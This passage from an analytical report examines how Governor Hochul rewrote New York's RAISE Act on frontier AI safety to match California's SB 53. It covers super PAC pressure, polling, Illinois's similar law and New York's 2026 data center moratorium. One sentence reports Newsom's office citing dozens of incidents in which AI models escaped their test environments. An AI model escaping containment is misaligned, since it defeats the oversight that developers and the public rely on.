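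The only evidence for that last step is an unnamed source, who told Lapowsky that "the super PAC scared her" and called this a gut reaction. Bores was also interpreting events rather than reporting something Hochul had told him. He had a political interest in making the attack look important, because his campaign benefited from the fight. In November he had told WIRED he wanted to thank the super PAC for "their partnership in raising up the issue" of AI regulation, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

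The advertisement itself is unlikely to have prompted the redline. Axios and Lapowsky both place it in the same week as the redline without giving the day, so it may have started afterwards. Hochul's staff also needed time to prepare a replacement for the whole bill. If the network influenced them, the November announcement is the more likely cause. CNN (2025) described the advertisement alongside another from the network that supported a congressional candidate named Gober, so its timing looks more like the start of a national campaign than an operation planned around one governor's deadline.

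### Did she have reason to fear it?

No public report from late 2025 describes a plan by Leading the Future to spend against Hochul. Its later spending went to other races. By July 2026, its two affiliates had been active in 10 Democratic House races and 18 Republican House and Senate races, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile of OpenAI's Chris Lehane by the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government.

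Other interests paid for the outside advertising that reporters found in the governor's race. Uber funded a super PAC advertisement praising Hochul for investing in children, according to WAMC's *Cute kids for NY Gov. Hochul, paid for by Uber* (2026). A group funded partly by entities connected to New York Knicks owner James Dolan had spent $1 million to help Blakeman.

Leading the Future's threat to Hochul in 2025 may have been real even though the network didn't attack her in 2026. By then she had signed a version of the bill that the network was willing to accept (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*, Associated Press, 2026). If the threat worked, the network had no need to carry it out. Whether it shaped her choice depends on what she could reasonably have expected in December 2025.

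Hochul had faced hostile super PACs before. In 2022, two outside groups spent more than $19 million to help her Republican opponent, Lee Zeldin, according to *Super PAC Forms to Boost Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican Challenger* (Bragg, 2026). She won by only 6.4 points, in the closest governor's race in decades. Some of her supporters were already warning about a repeat. While Stefanik was still running, the Empire Report op-ed *The MAGA Money Machine is Coming for New York* called outside money and the national trends behind it "the single greatest challenge for Democrats" in 2026.

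Leading the Future could have matched the 2022 spending. At the end of December 2025, its whole operation had $70 million in cash, NOTUS reported, about three and a half times what Hochul's campaign had. A large campaign fund reduces the danger from such a group but doesn't remove it, because the incumbent has to spend money answering attacks. Hochul's most likely opponent had also raised more than $10 million.

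It is harder to see how the network would have used its money against her. In the Democratic primary it could only have helped Delgado, who was running to her left and was unlikely to offer AI companies better terms. In the general election it would have had to help a Trump ally in a state where 62 percent of voters viewed Trump unfavorably. Several of the network's backers were major Trump donors, so Hochul could have used their attacks as proof that Trump's friends wanted her gone. Spending $20 million to punish a governor who was ahead by 19 points would also have left the network less to spend on Congress, where it hoped to win a national law.

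One of its reported backers, Ron Conway, was also on good terms with Hochul and had reportedly helped her raise money that fall. He could have used that connection to warn her, but his fundraising makes it unlikely that he was preparing to defeat her.

A threat to other New York Democrats might have worried her more. Bragg notes that Zeldin's strong showing in 2022 helped Republicans win congressional seats in New York, which helped them win the House. Hochul was trying to reverse those losses. In the first half of 2025 she raised more than $7 million for the state party to help its other candidates, according to City & State's *Hochul, Delgado tout fundraising totals*. A network that supported candidates of both parties could have hurt Democrats in close House districts without mentioning her. This fear would have been reasonable, but neither she nor anyone close to her is on record expressing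 it.

Hochul agreed to the new state office after the advertisement began, which also counts against the idea that the network frightened her. Leading the Future had attacked the RAISE Act as an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws", in a statement that Lapowsky quoted, and a governor anxious not to provoke the network would probably have refused the office. The threat may have made California's milder text more attractive to her, but the evidence for that is one person's guess and a coincidence in timing.

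### The poll that found 84 percent support

Supporters of the bill argued instead that the politics favored backing it. They often cited a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act and 8 percent opposed it. The bill had the support of 87 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans, and 64 percent of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who backed it. Beacon Research interviewed 1,002 registered voters online from 15 to 20 May 2025, before the bill passed. Its head, Matthew Shelter, published the results on 9 June in Empire Report, a New York political news site, under the title *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act; Hochul's Approval Surges*.

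The article is labeled "sponsored content" and doesn't name a client, so readers can't tell who paid for the poll. Shelter had long worked for the committee that elects Democrats to the State Assembly, where Bores served. The poll's numbers could still be accurate, but the article was written to persuade legislators. It called the bill "a political opportunity" three days before they passed it.

Shelter also left out the poll's exact question. The article describes the bill as requiring developers to test their most powerful models for dangers such as power-grid failures and automated crime before launching them. If respondents heard a similar description and no opposing argument, high support is unsurprising, because few people would tell a pollster that they oppose testing for such dangers.

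The breakdown by race also casts doubt on the 84 percent figure. Shelter reports support of 97 percent among Black voters, 90 percent among white voters and 79 percent among Hispanic voters. Most of the state's voters are white, so either support was much lower among voters outside these three groups, the sample was unusual, or the article contains a mistake. The bill was probably popular, but 84 percent is not a precise measure of its support.

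The poll is even less useful for judging the rewrite. Shelter's description of the bill fits Hochul's version nearly as well as the legislature's, since both made developers assess catastrophic risks and answer to the attorney general. Nobody asked voters whether they preferred a $10 million fine to a $1 million one, or a ban on release to a requirement to publish a plan. Advocates blurred the difference further when The Petition Site's *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act* said that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported "the bill's goals", which Hochul could claim to share. The poll therefore gave her a good reason not to veto the bill, but little reason to sign it unchanged.

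Independent polling found less agreement about AI in general. New Yorkers said by only 43 to 37 percent that its disadvantages were too great, according to Siena Research Institute's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI*. This doesn't contradict Shelter's result, because people can like a technology and still want safety rules for it. But it suggests that voters were not alarmed enough about AI to punish a governor for choosing the milder of two laws.

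AI was also a low priority for most voters. Rogelberg cites a national survey of more than 6,000 people by the firm Blue Rose, in which AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues, even after rising faster than any other. It had presumably ranked no higher when Hochul was deciding. This makes it hard to believe that all of the 64 percent who said they would reward a supporter of the bill would actually do so. People who have just heard a bill described favorably often say it would affect their vote, but months later they vote on prices, crime or their party.

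Hochul has resisted demands that were more popular than this one. In Siena's December poll, voters favored higher taxes on the wealthiest 5 percent of New Yorkers by 58 to 35 percent, and they were far more familiar with that issue. She has continued to oppose raising income taxes on the wealthy, according to Campbell's Gothamist article *Gov. Hochul won with a mandate from voters* (2026).

### What the parents asked for

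The parents who asked Hochul to sign the bill unchanged sent their letter on 12 December, three days after the redline. Some had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. Two students made a similar request in the Buffalo News two days later, according to Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push for Gov. Hochul* (2025). Because these appeals came after the redline but before the deal, they could have affected only the deal.

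Criticism from grieving parents could have hurt Hochul more than a poll could. Her office was telling reporters that she had led the way with laws "to protect children, families, and consumers", and a group of parents accusing her of siding with technology companies would have undermined that message. A veto would have made the accusation easy to understand, while a rewrite was harder to attack because she could still say she had signed the bill.

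The parents' arguments made it easier for Hochul to defend replacing the bill's text with that of California's SB 53. Their letter, which the Tech Oversight Project (2025) published, compared the two measures and praised both for relying on transparency, so she could reply that the parents had called them similar.

The parents also expected more from the June bill than it offered. The letter gives a model that "encourages self-harm in minors" as an example of a failure that would stop a release. But the ban applied only to what the bill called critical harm, meaning mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and a chatbot that harmed individual children would rarely, if ever, have met that definition. Neither version of the law did much about the danger that had brought many of these parents into the debate, so Hochul could weaken it without removing a protection their children would have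 had.

### The Manhattan primary

The fight over Bores eventually grew well beyond the December advertisement, which cost Think Big nearly $120,000. In January 2026 the group recorded another $326,000 for an advertisement that accused him of profiting from deportations, citing his past job at Palantir, a data company that works for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Bores denied having worked on the ICE contract and sent the group a cease-and-desist letter. The network wanted to defeat him over AI regulation, but it evidently concluded that attacking him over immigration would work better with Manhattan Democrats.

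Supporters of regulation formed their own super PACs. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $5.5 million spent for Bores and about $4.2 million against him. Rogelberg put the totals by the 23 June primary at roughly $19 million for him and $8 million against. Much of the spending for him therefore seems to have come in the last few weeks.

Rogelberg describes the contest as a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI, but this description oversimplifies the funding. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, the main organization behind Bores, but Public First's leader, Brad Carson, told Brown and colleagues that it had already raised $30 million from other groups. OpenAI says it does not direct Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given the network $25 million, about a third of its funding, according to the Revolving Door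 Project.

Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by 39 to 35 percent, or just over 4,000 votes. The result could be read as a lesson for or against regulating AI. Leading the Future's target lost, which might discourage other politicians from writing such bills. But Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act, and Carson had said before the vote, "We win either way." On election night, Lasher promised not to take his cues from either company.

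Both leading candidates supported AI rules, so the result can't show how voters felt about them. It also can't show what the attacks accomplished. Bores had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him, and some of it may have lost him votes, since his rivals called him a pawn in a corporate fight. Lasher had the endorsement of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The margin was four points, so any of these could have decided the race.

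A governor worried about super PACs might learn more from how much Leading the Future spent. It put $8 million into a single congressional primary, and the winner held much the same views on AI as the candidate it attacked. A statewide race against an incumbent would have cost far more. But politicians can fear attacks without proof that they work, and others will have noticed that Bores answered questions about Palantir for months.

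### Hochul's win in November

Hochul beat Blakeman on 3 November 2026 by about 20 points, three times her margin in 2022. The Associated Press called the race right after the polls closed (Lewis, 2026, *Hochul cruises to reelection*). Campbell reports that Hochul's share of the vote rose in all 62 counties and that she won eight counties she had lost in 2022, including Blakeman's own.

Hochul ran mainly on the cost of living. In describing her advertising, Campbell mentions free school meals, energy rebate checks, Hochul's moratorium on data centers and Blakeman's loyalty to Trump, but not the RAISE Act. If Hochul signed the law to campaign on it, she seems to have made little use of it, though she may have expected it to help her more than it did.

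The size of her win is also poor evidence of what voters thought of the law. Democrats did well across the country. In an October Marist poll of likely New York voters, 47 percent said their vote for Congress would be mostly a vote against Trump, and more respondents viewed Hochul unfavorably than favorably. In 2018, the previous midterm election with Trump in office, Andrew Cuomo won the governorship by 23 points without having signed any AI law. The election result can't isolate the effect of the RAISE Act because it doesn't show how the same voters would have treated Hochul if she had signed the June bill or vetoed it.

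Hochul's 20-point victory also does not show that she had nothing to fear eleven months earlier. In December 2025 she did not know that Stefanik would quit within ten days or that Delgado would be gone by February. Campbell notes that many voters later blamed Trump for higher gas prices caused by a war with Iran, which Hochul could not have predicted either. She did know that she was well ahead in the polls and that outside groups had helped make her last race uncomfortably close. Her campaign's private polling on the bill, or its messages about Leading the Future from those weeks, would show whether her lead or that close race mattered more to her, but neither has become public.

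## The case that New York and California were setting a Democratic standard

The election gave Hochul reasons to sign an AI safety law, but little reason to copy another state's almost word for word. The argument for a shared standard explains the copying. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, and President Trump was moving against states that tried to regulate it themselves. If two large Democratic states adopted the same text, they could set a national rule without waiting for Congress.

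### The strategy in its supporters' words

Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, not the governor, gave the fullest public statement of this strategy. She told WSKG that a shared text would become "a de facto national standard" because "every major tech company is in New York and California". She welcomed the prospect of "responsible Blue State governors taking the reins". In another statement, in Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, she called a national standard "what the country needs".

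Hochul said something similar on 8 December 2025, though less directly. She told reporters "We are an AI supportive state" and said it would be "devastating" if the federal government took away governors' power to protect their residents. But she also said of AI rules, "It should come from them", presenting state law as a substitute for a federal law she would have preferred.

That week Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that New York's approach "should be a model for the nation", but declined to discuss the details of the bill. Since Hochul's staff had taken the text from California, the phrase makes more sense if the model was the agreement between the two states. Hochul came closer to saying so in her signing statement, where she contrasted the "unified benchmark" with a federal government that "lags behind", as Axios reported.

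### What a second copy could add

Large developers already had to comply with California's SB 53, so critics thought New York's copy would mainly add a second enforcer. Lapowsky contrasted New York's law with the technology industry's earlier campaign for copycat privacy laws. When a state copies a privacy law, its residents gain rights they did not have under the other state's law. SB 53 regulates the developer, and New Yorkers can read the safety plans that companies publish to comply with it.

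A second enforcer is useful because New York's law would still apply if California's attorney general chose not to act or a judge blocked SB 53. But a stricter New York law would have provided the same backup. Matching California's law added only a political benefit, because a third legislature can more easily adopt a text that two big states already use. The strategy therefore made sense only if other states were likely to follow.

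Critics also worried that stricter laws would become harder to pass if other states copied California's text. One of Lapowsky's sources said SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and that Hochul's proposal would make it "suddenly become the ceiling". States would still have the legal right to pass something stronger, but lobbyists could describe any stricter bill as a threat to uniformity, and that argument would become more persuasive with each state that adopted the same text. Bores instead called California's law a "good first step that states should build upon".

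### Would a matching law be safer from Trump?

Trump's executive order of 11 December gave Hochul another possible reason to match California. WSKG reported that she acknowledged she was now considering the order in her decision, but she did not say how it affected her thinking. It could have been a reason to veto the bill, to sign a milder version or to defy Trump by signing the June text.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and states with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. Two of the order's complaints matter for the RAISE Act.

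The first complaint was that state laws create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". Matching California weakens that complaint and would also help New York answer a claim that its law burdened interstate commerce by imposing conflicting duties.

The second complaint concerned laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Matching California offers no protection against this complaint, because SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and copying it added to what New York made developers publish. Because the texts are identical, if a judge found that one of California's disclosure rules violated the First Amendment, companies could also use the same reasoning against New York's.

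A White House draft of the order, leaked in November, singled out SB 53 as a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Summary of Differences Between Draft and Final AI Executive Order*. The final order dropped that passage, and the only state law it mentions is Colorado's (DLA Piper, 2025). But when Hochul sent her redline, the leaked draft was still the best public guide to what Trump would do. If she had mainly wanted a text that Trump would leave alone, she is unlikely to have chosen SB 53.

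The deal with legislators didn't stop Republicans from objecting to New York's law either. On 19 February 2026, Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York asked the Commerce Department to put the RAISE Act on its list, S&P Global reported. Hochul had not yet signed the amending bill, so the June text was still law. Their request therefore doesn't show whether the amended version would have satisfied them.

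The order had little visible effect in its first six months. The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January, but Commerce missed its March deadline and still had not published a list in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). That month the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported no indication that the administration had sued a state or withheld money under the order, so it was still unclear whether a matching law was safer.

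The order gave Hochul a convenient excuse to veto the bill, but she signed it eight days later. The order may have made a common front with California more appealing to her, but it explains her defiant signing statement better than it explains the terms of the redline.

### Newsom's path to SB 53

Newsom had also vetoed an ambitious AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 before signing a milder one, SB 53, a year later. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced both. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that California legislators had weakened SB 53 too after industry lobbying. By copying SB 53, Hochul brought into New York's law concessions that companies had already won in California.

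The companies had helped shape the California text before Tech:NYC recommended it to New York, which complicates the idea that Democrats set the industry's standard. Hochul could sincerely have wanted the two states to share one law and still have ended up with the one companies found easiest to accept.

There is no public evidence that Hochul and Newsom coordinated. Published accounts of the Albany talks mention Hochul's staff, legislators and lobbyists, but not Newsom's office. The text of SB 53 was public, so her staff could copy it without his help. They may have spoken privately, and Hochul's office has released too few meeting records to rule that out.

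The final deal is some evidence against a firm agreement between Hochul and Newsom. If she had promised him a common text, she would have had a reason to resist changes to it, yet she accepted several. Tech:NYC thanked her for "largely" aligning the two laws. The new state office can also write its own rules, so New York could still move away from California later. Hochul seems to have wanted laws similar enough for companies to follow together, and to have cared less whether they stayed identical.

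### Illinois copies both states

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, a Democrat, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which uses the same basic text as the New York and California laws. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states have about 20 percent of the country's population but 40 percent of its AI market (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

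The table compares the three laws. The Illinois column follows Dougherty and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act | Illinois's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue at which the full duties apply | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
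| Maximum fines | $1 million | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

Illinois took New York's reporting deadline and higher fines for repeat violations, included whistleblower rules as California had, and added an audit that neither state required. This is the best evidence for Bores's claim, in the release announcing the signing, that he and Gounardes had "raised the floor for what AI safety legislation can look like". The sponsors deserve more of the credit than Hochul, because the deadline and the higher repeat fines, which Illinois shares with New York but not California, were both changes they had won to her redline.

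Illinois's law is further evidence for Samuels's prediction that a shared text would attract other states. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the three states could lead by "advancing aligned frameworks". Anthropic also supported the bill, which passed the Illinois House unanimously and drew only five votes against it in the Senate, all from Republicans. The three governors who signed these laws are all Democrats, but the Illinois bill had wide Republican support.

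Lawyers disagree about whether three similar laws amount to a standard. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the states have effectively created one for companies to comply with. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written for the law firm Skadden, describes the Illinois law as part of "an emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are reasonable, because a company can reuse most of its safety plan in all three states but needs an auditor only for Illinois.

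No fourth state had joined by the fall. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in October, compared the same three laws. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Legislators in 47 states had introduced more than 600 AI bills, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety* (Curi, 2026), so one additional state in a year is a modest result.

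### Democrats who court the industry and confront it

Like Hochul, other Democratic governors wanted both AI companies and AI rules. In Massachusetts, Governor Maura Healey was trying to attract AI businesses with an economic development bill. In July 2026 the state Senate added a requirement that outside experts review leading developers' models for catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. Healey's original proposal had no such requirement, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). The bill meant to attract AI businesses now also contained the strictest AI safety rules that any state was considering.

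Newsom was combining the two approaches by September. He attacked Trump and Congress for being "asleep at the wheel", but OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the two bills on outside AI audits that he had just signed. Curi described California as filling the gap left by Congress while staying largely aligned with the companies it regulated. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to carry out those laws faster. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that his order also revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

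Pritzker criticized Washington more harshly than he did the AI companies. At his signing ceremony, he said many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from an unregulated industry. Anthropic sent representatives to the event.

By then a Democrat could gain more from this subject than Hochul could have expected in December 2025. Curi linked the new activity to the 2028 presidential race, in which Newsom, Pritzker and former vice president Kamala Harris were potential candidates. *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (Sloan, 2026) reports that governors in Maryland, Oregon and Virginia also issued orders or took other steps in September. Not all of this concerned frontier models, since the order by Virginia's Abigail Spanberger dealt with data centers (Teale, 2026, *Governors take major actions on AI*).

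A shared standard could have appealed to Hochul as a way to build a national reputation. *Hochul's reelection boosts her political capital* (Roy, 2026) quotes a former state legislator who said after her re-election that she now had "the potential to be a national figure". But he and the other observers Roy interviewed cited her margin of victory and her attacks on Trump, and none mentioned the RAISE Act. There is no sign that she was planning for a national role when she wrote the redline.

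According to *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the National Governors Association called in November 2026 for a federal framework to handle national AI risks, with states protecting consumers, workers and children. Catastrophes caused by frontier models are national risks, so governors as a group were not asking to keep responsibility for them. Their position is close to Hochul's argument on 8 December that the rules should come from Washington.

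### Did the minimum become a maximum?

The Massachusetts bill was the first clear case of a company using the shared text to oppose a stricter bill. OpenAI asked states to adopt a uniform standard in line with Illinois's law. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." Lapowsky's source had feared this argument, but the law OpenAI now held up as the standard included a yearly audit, which made it stricter than SB 53.

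Anthropic, however, praised the Massachusetts proposal, which makes it harder to say that "the industry" wanted a ceiling. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the bill was still stuck in negotiations between the two chambers as of 3 December. The House version has no frontier AI provisions, and the bill will die if legislators don't agree by 5 January. Its failure would not prove that the shared text had blocked it, because the bill also covers housing and many other matters.

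Only Congress could set a binding limit on how far state AI laws go. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The developer requirements resembled those in New York's and California's laws, but the ban would probably have stopped the two states from enforcing them. Supporters of a shared state text could therefore see Congress adopt similar requirements and still lose their state laws. The Associated Press reported that a bipartisan House draft released that month met fierce criticism from leading members of both parties.

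California provides the clearest evidence against the ceiling theory. On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations for the state to set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and limit AI systems that build their own successors. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposes emergency powers to shut down dangerous models. The recommendations have no legal force yet, but they go far beyond disclosure.

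AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, praised the report for recommending that heavy spending on AI research should be enough to make a company a large developer, whatever its revenue. That would undo California's revenue test, which Hochul had copied into the RAISE Act. It would also bring California closer to the June version of the act, from before she adopted that test.

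These changes don't prove her choice was right. Newsom's office justified the recommendations by citing dozens of recent incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments, so events in 2026 may have pushed California further than anything New York did. If Hochul had signed the June bill, Illinois might have copied a stronger text, or Trump's task force might have sued New York first and deterred other states. Still, by December 2026 the shared text had not stopped Illinois from adding to it or California's leaders from planning to replace much of it.

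Newsom leaves office in January. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, said California has the country's first frontier AI safety law but "does not yet have the strongest", according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). Becerra promised to move quickly with the legislature on mandatory standards and outside verification. If they succeed, Hochul can keep her "unified benchmark" only by asking New York legislators for a stricter law.

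## The 2026 data center moratorium

In 2026 Hochul again had to weigh AI investment against voters' objections, this time to data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. In May she told reporters, "I'm not talking about a flat-out moratorium", and said she didn't want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry. But on 14 July she became the first governor to halt state environmental permits for the largest data centers. *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the pause was central to her re-election campaign by October.

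Many of the companies and lobbyists from the RAISE Act fight were involved again, so the reversal helps test the explanations for Hochul's rewrite of the act. The comparison is imperfect because data centers, unlike the RAISE Act, can raise household electricity bills.

### How Executive Order No. 62 works

The order requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop work on applications to build or expand any data center that uses, or can use, 50 megawatts or more. Fifty megawatts could supply more than 45,000 homes. The freeze covers discretionary permits, which officials may refuse or attach conditions to.

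The moratorium lasts until the Department of Public Service, which regulates utilities, finishes a "generic" environmental impact statement. This is a single study of the whole industry, which agencies can then use when they judge individual projects. The department must take public comments, hold a hearing, and examine energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Hochul describes the pause as lasting up to a year, but the order sets no deadline for the study, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The pause will last longer than a year if the study does.

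The moratorium does not stop every project. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the environmental department can keep processing any application it had judged complete before the order, and that projects needing no further discretionary permit from the department can go ahead. Local governments can still issue their own permits. The order also exempts buildings used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including Empire AI's center.

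The best-known project in doubt is a 500-megawatt data center in Genesee County, between Buffalo and Rochester. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) put its cost at $19.4 billion. Hochul's staff expected the order to affect the project if it still needed state permits.

Agencies are supposed to use the pause to write the rules that will follow it. Empire State Development, which had 60 days to publish guidance for towns negotiating with developers, suggested $1 million in local benefits per megawatt. At that rate, the Genesee project would provide $500 million, or about 2.6 percent of its cost. The Department of Public Service must hold a technical conference on connecting large users to the grid by 31 December 2026 and publish proposals by 12 February 2027. Hochul also plans to ask legislators in 2027 to repeal the sales tax exemptions for data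 centers.

### Why data centers can raise household bills

By May 2026, requests to connect data centers to New York's grid totaled nearly 12 gigawatts of demand, more than 8 of which had joined the queue in 2025. Assemblymember Didi Barrett, who leads the Assembly's energy committee, said the roughly 30 large projects could together use as much power as all of New York City, according to WSHU's *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium* (2026). Some of them may never be built. The state had few large data centers when Hochul signed the order, according to the Associated Press (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*).

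Connecting a large data center can require new substations and power lines. If a utility recovers the cost through its general rates, households help pay for equipment that serves one company. A large new user can also make everyone's power more expensive, because grid operators normally use the cheapest power plants first, and the last plant they need sets the wholesale price.

Another risk is that a data center will fail before the utility recovers what it spent to serve it. For example, a utility might spend $200 million on equipment for a data center and plan to recover the money over 40 years. If the data center closes after five years, other customers may have to pay most of the remaining cost. Hochul's order asks regulators to consider a fund that would collect money from data centers up front and include an insurance pool against such losses.

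A data center that pays for its own connection and power can lower other customers' bills by sharing the grid's fixed costs. NetChoice, the technology trade group that had lobbied for a veto of the RAISE Act, argued that other states had protected ratepayers without halting investment. It also cited a pledge to cover energy costs that Trump had secured from leading technology companies.

This is a good argument for changing what data centers pay, and Hochul had already started on that. In February she announced that state regulators would review who pays for grid connections, according to a FingerLakes1.com staff report, *Hochul moves to make data centers pay for grid upgrades* (2026). Five months later there were still no new rules. A pause stops developers from getting environmental permits before the rules exist, but it does not remove anyone from the grid queue.

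### The Legislature's broader bill

Legislators had passed their own moratorium on 4 June, in the Responsible Data Center Development Act (A11560 in the Assembly). The Senate vote was 43–17, according to TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers*. The 43 votes in favor are one more than the Senate would need to override a veto, but legislators who support a bill don't always vote to override a veto of it.

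The table compares the two measures. It draws mainly on DLA Piper and on Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

| | Hochul's order | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which the pause applies | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Length of the pause | Until the state finishes its study | One year |
| Projects already under way | Exempt if the state had judged the permit application complete | Exempt if construction has begun when the law takes effect |
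| Electricity and water charges | Agencies study options for grid costs and water rules | New rate classes for data centers |
| Local benefits | Guidance for towns | Large data centers must fund a local program |
| Public hearings | On the statewide study | Also on individual projects |
| Renewable power and labor standards | No renewable requirement; labor standards only as guidance | Requirements that start at 5 megawatts |

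The gap between the 20- and 50-megawatt thresholds probably affects little of the electricity requested, though it attracted much of the attention. Thirty projects with requests totaling nearly 12 gigawatts would average about 400 megawatts each. Even if ten of them fell between the two thresholds, they would account for less than 5 percent of the total.

The larger difference is that the bill would create duties that only another law could remove, whereas Hochul can withdraw her order at any time. Newsday (2026) reported that the bill would require data centers to get at least a third of their energy from renewable sources.

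The order could be stricter because it may last longer than a year and has no exemption for a project that has started construction but still lacks a complete permit application. Assemblymember Anna Kelles, who had originally wanted a three-year moratorium, welcomed the open-ended pause. She called the order "a step in the right direction" in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*.

Hochul's staff told Axios that the bill was "complicated" and that an order was the fastest way to act, and said they would keep negotiating. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie said Hochul had told him that she wanted to keep talking and that the order did not mean a veto, according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). The Rockland County Business Journal, however, predicted that she would veto the bill now that she had her own pause.

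Through the fall, supporters kept pressing Governor Hochul to sign the broader data center bill. About 200 people gathered in Lansing, near Ithaca, to ask her to sign it, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (FingerLakes1.com staff, 2026). *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's Senate sponsor, was still rallying for it on 2 December, while it was on its way to the governor. Hochul has until the end of the year to sign it, veto it or ask for amendments.

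### Is this the RAISE Act again?

The dispute over the data center bill resembled the one over the RAISE Act. Legislators passed a bill in June, Hochul left it undecided into December, and she offered a narrower measure that Tech:NYC liked better. She had said the RAISE Act lacked specificity, and her staff similarly said the data center bill needed more work. Gonzalez expected the talks to produce clearer guidelines for public hearings, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026).

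But we can infer little from the late decision, because Hochul decides many contested bills late. *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) notes that she didn't sign a medical aid in dying bill until mid-December 2025.

Hochul also left the sponsors' bill alone and imposed part of it at once, whereas in 2025 she had sent sponsors a redline. Gonzalez appeared with her at the signing and told Axios she was "really supportive" of the approach. The difference is partly due to the governor's legal powers. Hochul could tell her own agencies to stop processing permits, but she could not have created the RAISE Act's fines by executive order.

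The order may still have strengthened her position in the talks. Voters who wanted a pause now had one, so a veto would do her less political harm than it would have in June. Legislators had to argue for rate classes and hearing requirements instead of a pause, and those are harder to rally the public around.

Hochul was reluctant to go much further than California on the frontier AI law in 2025, but with the 2026 data center moratorium she went further than any other state and boasted to ABC News that New York wanted "to be the first to get it right." She narrowed what the legislature passed in both years, but she used another state's law as the model only in 2025.

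If Hochul insists on an amendment that raises the bill's threshold to 50 megawatts and removes the lasting duties, she will have repeated most of what she did to the RAISE Act. Signing the bill with minor changes would be a significant departure from that approach.

### What voters, unions and companies thought

In June, Siena Research Institute (2026) asked 1,120 registered voters whether several measures the Legislature had passed would be good or bad for New York. One was "A one-year moratorium on new permits for large data centers in New York". Forty-six percent of respondents said it would be good, 21 percent said it would be bad, 17 percent were in the middle, and 16 percent didn't know or wouldn't answer. Democrats favored it by 53 to 16 percent and Republicans by 40 to 27 percent.

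Siena finished these interviews on 23 June, three weeks before Hochul acted. The question didn't mention her, electricity bills or the job losses a moratorium might cause, so it measured a first reaction. A third of voters had no firm view. Still, a moratorium had more Republican supporters than opponents and also appealed to Democrats, which is rare for a policy in New York.

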